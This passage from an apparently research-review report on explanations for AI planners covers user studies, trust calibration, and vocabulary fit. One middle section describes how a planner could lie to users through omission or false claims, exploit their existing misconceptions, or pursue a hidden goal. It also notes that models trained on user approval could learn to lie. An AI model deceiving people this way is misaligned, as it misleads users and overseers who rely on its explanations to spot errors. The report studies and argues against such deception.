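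The choice of test cases affects the score as much as the explanation does. When the follow-up question differed only in a word such as "some" or "all", participants were right 82% of the time without any explanation. Hong and Roth found that people often assume the model will repeat its answer, which works when little has changed. In the hospital, someone who has learned only that the robot uses the corridor would predict its route correctly every morning that theatre has the lift. To find out whether they know the reason, a researcher has to include mornings when the lift is free.

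### Satisfied with the schedule

*A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning* (Liu, McAreavey and Liu, 2024) uses a planner that schedules a household's appliances and battery for a week, to buy electricity when it is cheap. The 128 participants judged schedules for two fictional people: Alice, who works office hours, and Bob, who works nights. Sixty-three participants could ask about a schedule by adding a requirement, such as a different time for the dishwasher. The program then showed them an alternative schedule and how many pence it would add to the bill. The other 65 saw only the recommended schedule. All participants gave ratings from 1 to 7.

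| Average rating, with / without explanations | Alice | p | Bob | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The schedule is easy to understand | 5.58 / 5.22 | 0.055 | 5.33 / 5.08 | 0.169 |
| I am satisfied with the schedule | 5.72 / 5.34 | 0.033 | 5.63 / 5.02 | 0.010 |
| The schedule will be useful | 5.94 / 5.57 | 0.029 | 5.58 / 5.20 | 0.076 |

Satisfaction ratings were significantly higher for both schedules, and usefulness ratings were significantly higher for one. Ease of understanding was not significantly higher for either. These results come from one-sided tests, which test only whether explanations raise the ratings. With ordinary two-sided tests, the p-values double and only satisfaction with Bob's schedule remains significant. The study had no quiz or planning task, so it can't show whether people who asked questions understood the schedule any better.

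The median participant with explanations also spent 55 minutes on the study, compared with 15 minutes for the others, mainly because the planner took almost two minutes to answer a question. Participants had to ask at least five questions about each schedule. The wait could have annoyed them, or the effort could have made them more attached to the result, so the ratings reflect more than the content of the explanations.

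An explanation with perfect fidelity to a model reproduces the model's mistakes. Several participants pointed out that the dryer should run after the washing machine. Liu and colleagues had considered such a rule but left it out to keep the task simple and save computing time. A program using their model can therefore state correctly how much a different drying time would cost, even though the model allows clothes to be dried before they are washed.

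In the 131-person study of conversational explanations, too, the conversation group found the explanations more helpful but did not make better plans.

### Understanding more without trusting more

*The value of real-time automated explanations in stochastic planning* (Goldman, Bustin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies, with 800 participants who experienced simulated rides in an automated car. It compared people who received explanations during the ride, from the planner that controlled the car's manoeuvres, with people who saw only the car's changing display. Those who received explanations reported significantly less misunderstanding.

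Trust rose significantly only in a restricted set of participants, which included people over 60 who had used driver-assistance systems before and had no negative attitude towards them. Reported understanding increased in a wider set, which included people with no such experience as long as they didn't distrust the technology beforehand. The explanations thus did most for people who were not already opposed to these systems. These subgroup results need some caution, because if researchers compare enough subgroups, a few will show an effect by chance.

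A general rise in trust would not have been a clear success either. Goldman and colleagues write that users need an appropriate level of trust. If an explanation shows that the car has mistaken a plastic bag for a pedestrian, a sensible passenger will trust it less. To test whether explanations lead to appropriate trust, a study has to include both good and bad decisions and check whether people can tell them apart.

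### Untrue explanations that users accept

An explanation can be false and still do well on nearly every measure. Suppose the theatre staff are using the lift because the robot has just delivered their instruments, and a nurse asks why her dressings came by the corridor. "The lift is broken" is shorter than the true explanation, uses words she knows, and makes the corridor the best route in her mental model. She can also answer questions about it. But she may then send patients the long way round for the rest of the day. A fidelity check would reveal the error, as would a test asking her to predict what the robot will do in the hour after the operation, but a satisfaction questionnaire would not.

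Model reconciliation can produce such explanations if they no longer have to agree with the planner's model. Chakraborti and colleagues required this agreement when they proposed the method in 2017, and noted that a planner without the restriction could deceive people. *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, by Chakraborti and Kambhampati, examines what happens when the restriction is removed. The robot may then say anything that makes its plan look best, even if the plan isn't optimal in the robot's own model. Kambhampati told ASU News in *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019), "once I have a mental model of you, I can manipulate it".

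In an example from Chakraborti and Kambhampati, a supervisor asks a robot in a damaged building for a photograph of the swimming pool and wonders why it takes a roundabout route. The true explanation has to correct the supervisor's model twice, because rubble blocks the way in two places. A single false statement would also make the route seem reasonable. The robot could deny that there is a door between the engine room and the pool, or claim that rubble blocks this door. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call the denial a lie of omission, because it removes the door from the supervisor's model, and the false claim about rubble a lie of commission.

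Finding lies takes more computation than finding true explanations. If two models differ in three features, a search limited to true explanations has at most eight corrected models to consider. If each model has 20 features, a search that also allows lies has up to $2^{40}$ models to consider, or about a trillion.

#### Agreeing with what the user already believes

A user can also keep a false belief when every statement in an explanation is true. The smallest explanation for the new nurse was the rule about held lifts, which left her believing that the laundry cart was still on the ramp. Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that a system that minimises its explanations may deliberately leave known misconceptions uncorrected, as long as they don't affect the current plan. A system that questions the user first can even use the gaps it finds in her knowledge to shorten the explanation. They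 find this worrying but legitimate under the usual definitions.

A false explanation is even more likely to satisfy users if it matches what they already believe. The experienced nurse mistook "zone_7_state = 2" for a fault. If the robot's display now reads "fault in zone 7", she will find this clear and convincing because it tells her nothing new. On a questionnaire, she would appear as satisfied as a colleague whose mistake the system had corrected. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to record what people believe beforehand and check afterwards whether the wrong beliefs have gone.

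The system may not need to say anything. People have no reason to question a robot that always does what they expect, even if its goal differs from the one they have in mind. In a playful version of the swimming pool example, the robot takes the expected route over the rubble because its goal is to spend the afternoon by the pool.

#### Whether people would allow it

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, asked 147 online participants about deception in an imaginary search after an earthquake. Of these, 49 considered lying to a human teammate, 50 judged a robot that misled a human, and 48 considered misleading a robot themselves. In one scenario, a short but false explanation replaced several true corrections.

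Across all the scenarios, opinions split into two camps with few people in between. Participants approved of white lies in explanations more than some other kinds of manipulation, but support was clearest, at about 60%, among those who would be lying to a robot. When participants learned that the teammate would find out, approval of the white lie disappeared unless the teammate was a robot. The results therefore give only weak support for letting robots lie to people. The events were also imagined, so no participant experienced the consequences of believing a lie.

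The argument for permitting such lies applies when time or communication is limited. A rescue team might save lives if one short sentence sends everybody in the right direction. Sreedharan and colleagues add that the full explanation may take a person too long to process. Medicine has precedents, since doctors used to conceal bad news for the patient's benefit, and placebos can relieve symptoms.

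But even on these terms, the swimming pool lie isn't necessary, because a good abstraction can often be just as brief and still be true. In the earthquake study, participants also considered the statement that the left and right parts of the upper map have no connection, which is true and about as short as the lie. The robot hadn't used this statement to make the plan, yet only 15% of the people with a human teammate objected to it, and support was stronger when the explainer was a robot.

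There are other reasons not to permit lies. The robot may be wrong, for instance because of a faulty sensor. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that a lie can then have unexpected consequences, and that people may judge it much more harshly than an honest mistake. A truthful explanation also gives the user a chance to find the error. If the robot says that rubble blocks a passage, somebody can go and check, but a made-up story about a missing door would send them to the wrong place.

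Lies also do damage over time. Chakraborti and Kambhampati note that placebos work only while patients trust their doctors, and that support for deceiving patients has declined. They also ask what a user who hasn't heard the whole truth is consenting to, citing the British case of Chester v Afshar, in which a surgeon was held liable for not mentioning a 1–2% risk of paralysis. The survey *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) gives the example of a household robot that breaks a cup, buys a new one and explains that the old one was dirty. It accepts that strict accuracy doesn't always build trust between people, but warns that if a robot only lied, its explanations would lose their meaning. Kumar and colleagues take the firmest position, that explanation systems should never give false explanations to satisfy or persuade a user.

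These reasons seem decisive for a nurse who works with the same robot every day. She depends on its explanations to find out when it has gone wrong, and if she discovered one lie, she would have to check everything it told her.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati reassure readers that deception of this kind doesn't happen by accident, because somebody has to program it. That holds for a search through task models, but probably not for a language model that learns from users' reactions. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an AI lie as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. The definition doesn't depend on intentions, so a model trained to give explanations that users accept could end up lying even though nobody asked it to.

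### Testing the words alone, and testing people at work

Fit with the user's vocabulary is the measure that most directly addresses the problem with the display that reads "rerouted: zone_7_state = 2", but researchers have tested its effect the least. A simple score would be the percentage of terms in an explanation that the user knows. The nurse knows one of the display's two terms, so it scores 50%. "The lift is held" scores 100%, although her definition of when a hold begins may differ from the one the robot uses.

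Vázquez and colleagues measured how well explanations fit their intended readers by asking five computer scientists, not the readers themselves, to guess who each explanation was for. Overall, they were right for 49.8% of the explanations of the building-site plan and 62.4% for the farm. This is better than chance, but the judges varied widely, and none had a background in finance, although some explanations were meant for finance experts. Fouilhé and colleagues consider it crucial to adapt the vocabulary to the user, but their translator doesn't do this, so their study can't show what adapted words contribute.

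No study found for this report gives every participant the same reason for a planner's choice and changes only the terms, though one may exist. Kumar and colleagues kept the correction the same but added a diagram. The Sokoban comparison and Vasileiou and Yeoh's study with Greek letters changed the content of the explanations along with the terms. Familiar words plausibly help by themselves, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

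Similarly, no known study has measured whether a planner's explanations improve the decisions of working experts who use them in their own jobs. The bank employees who judged explanations of desk schedules come closest, but they only said which explanations they preferred. The Coast Guard watchstanders commented on mock-ups of a tool for emergency calls, and the aerospace professionals sorted cards. Most of the experiments that measured scores or completion times used students or people recruited online, who had learned the task a few minutes earlier. These participants had no habits or vocabulary of their own for the task, so their terms were unlikely to differ from the planner's unless the researchers created a mismatch. Khan names a study with mission operators as the next step for certificates.
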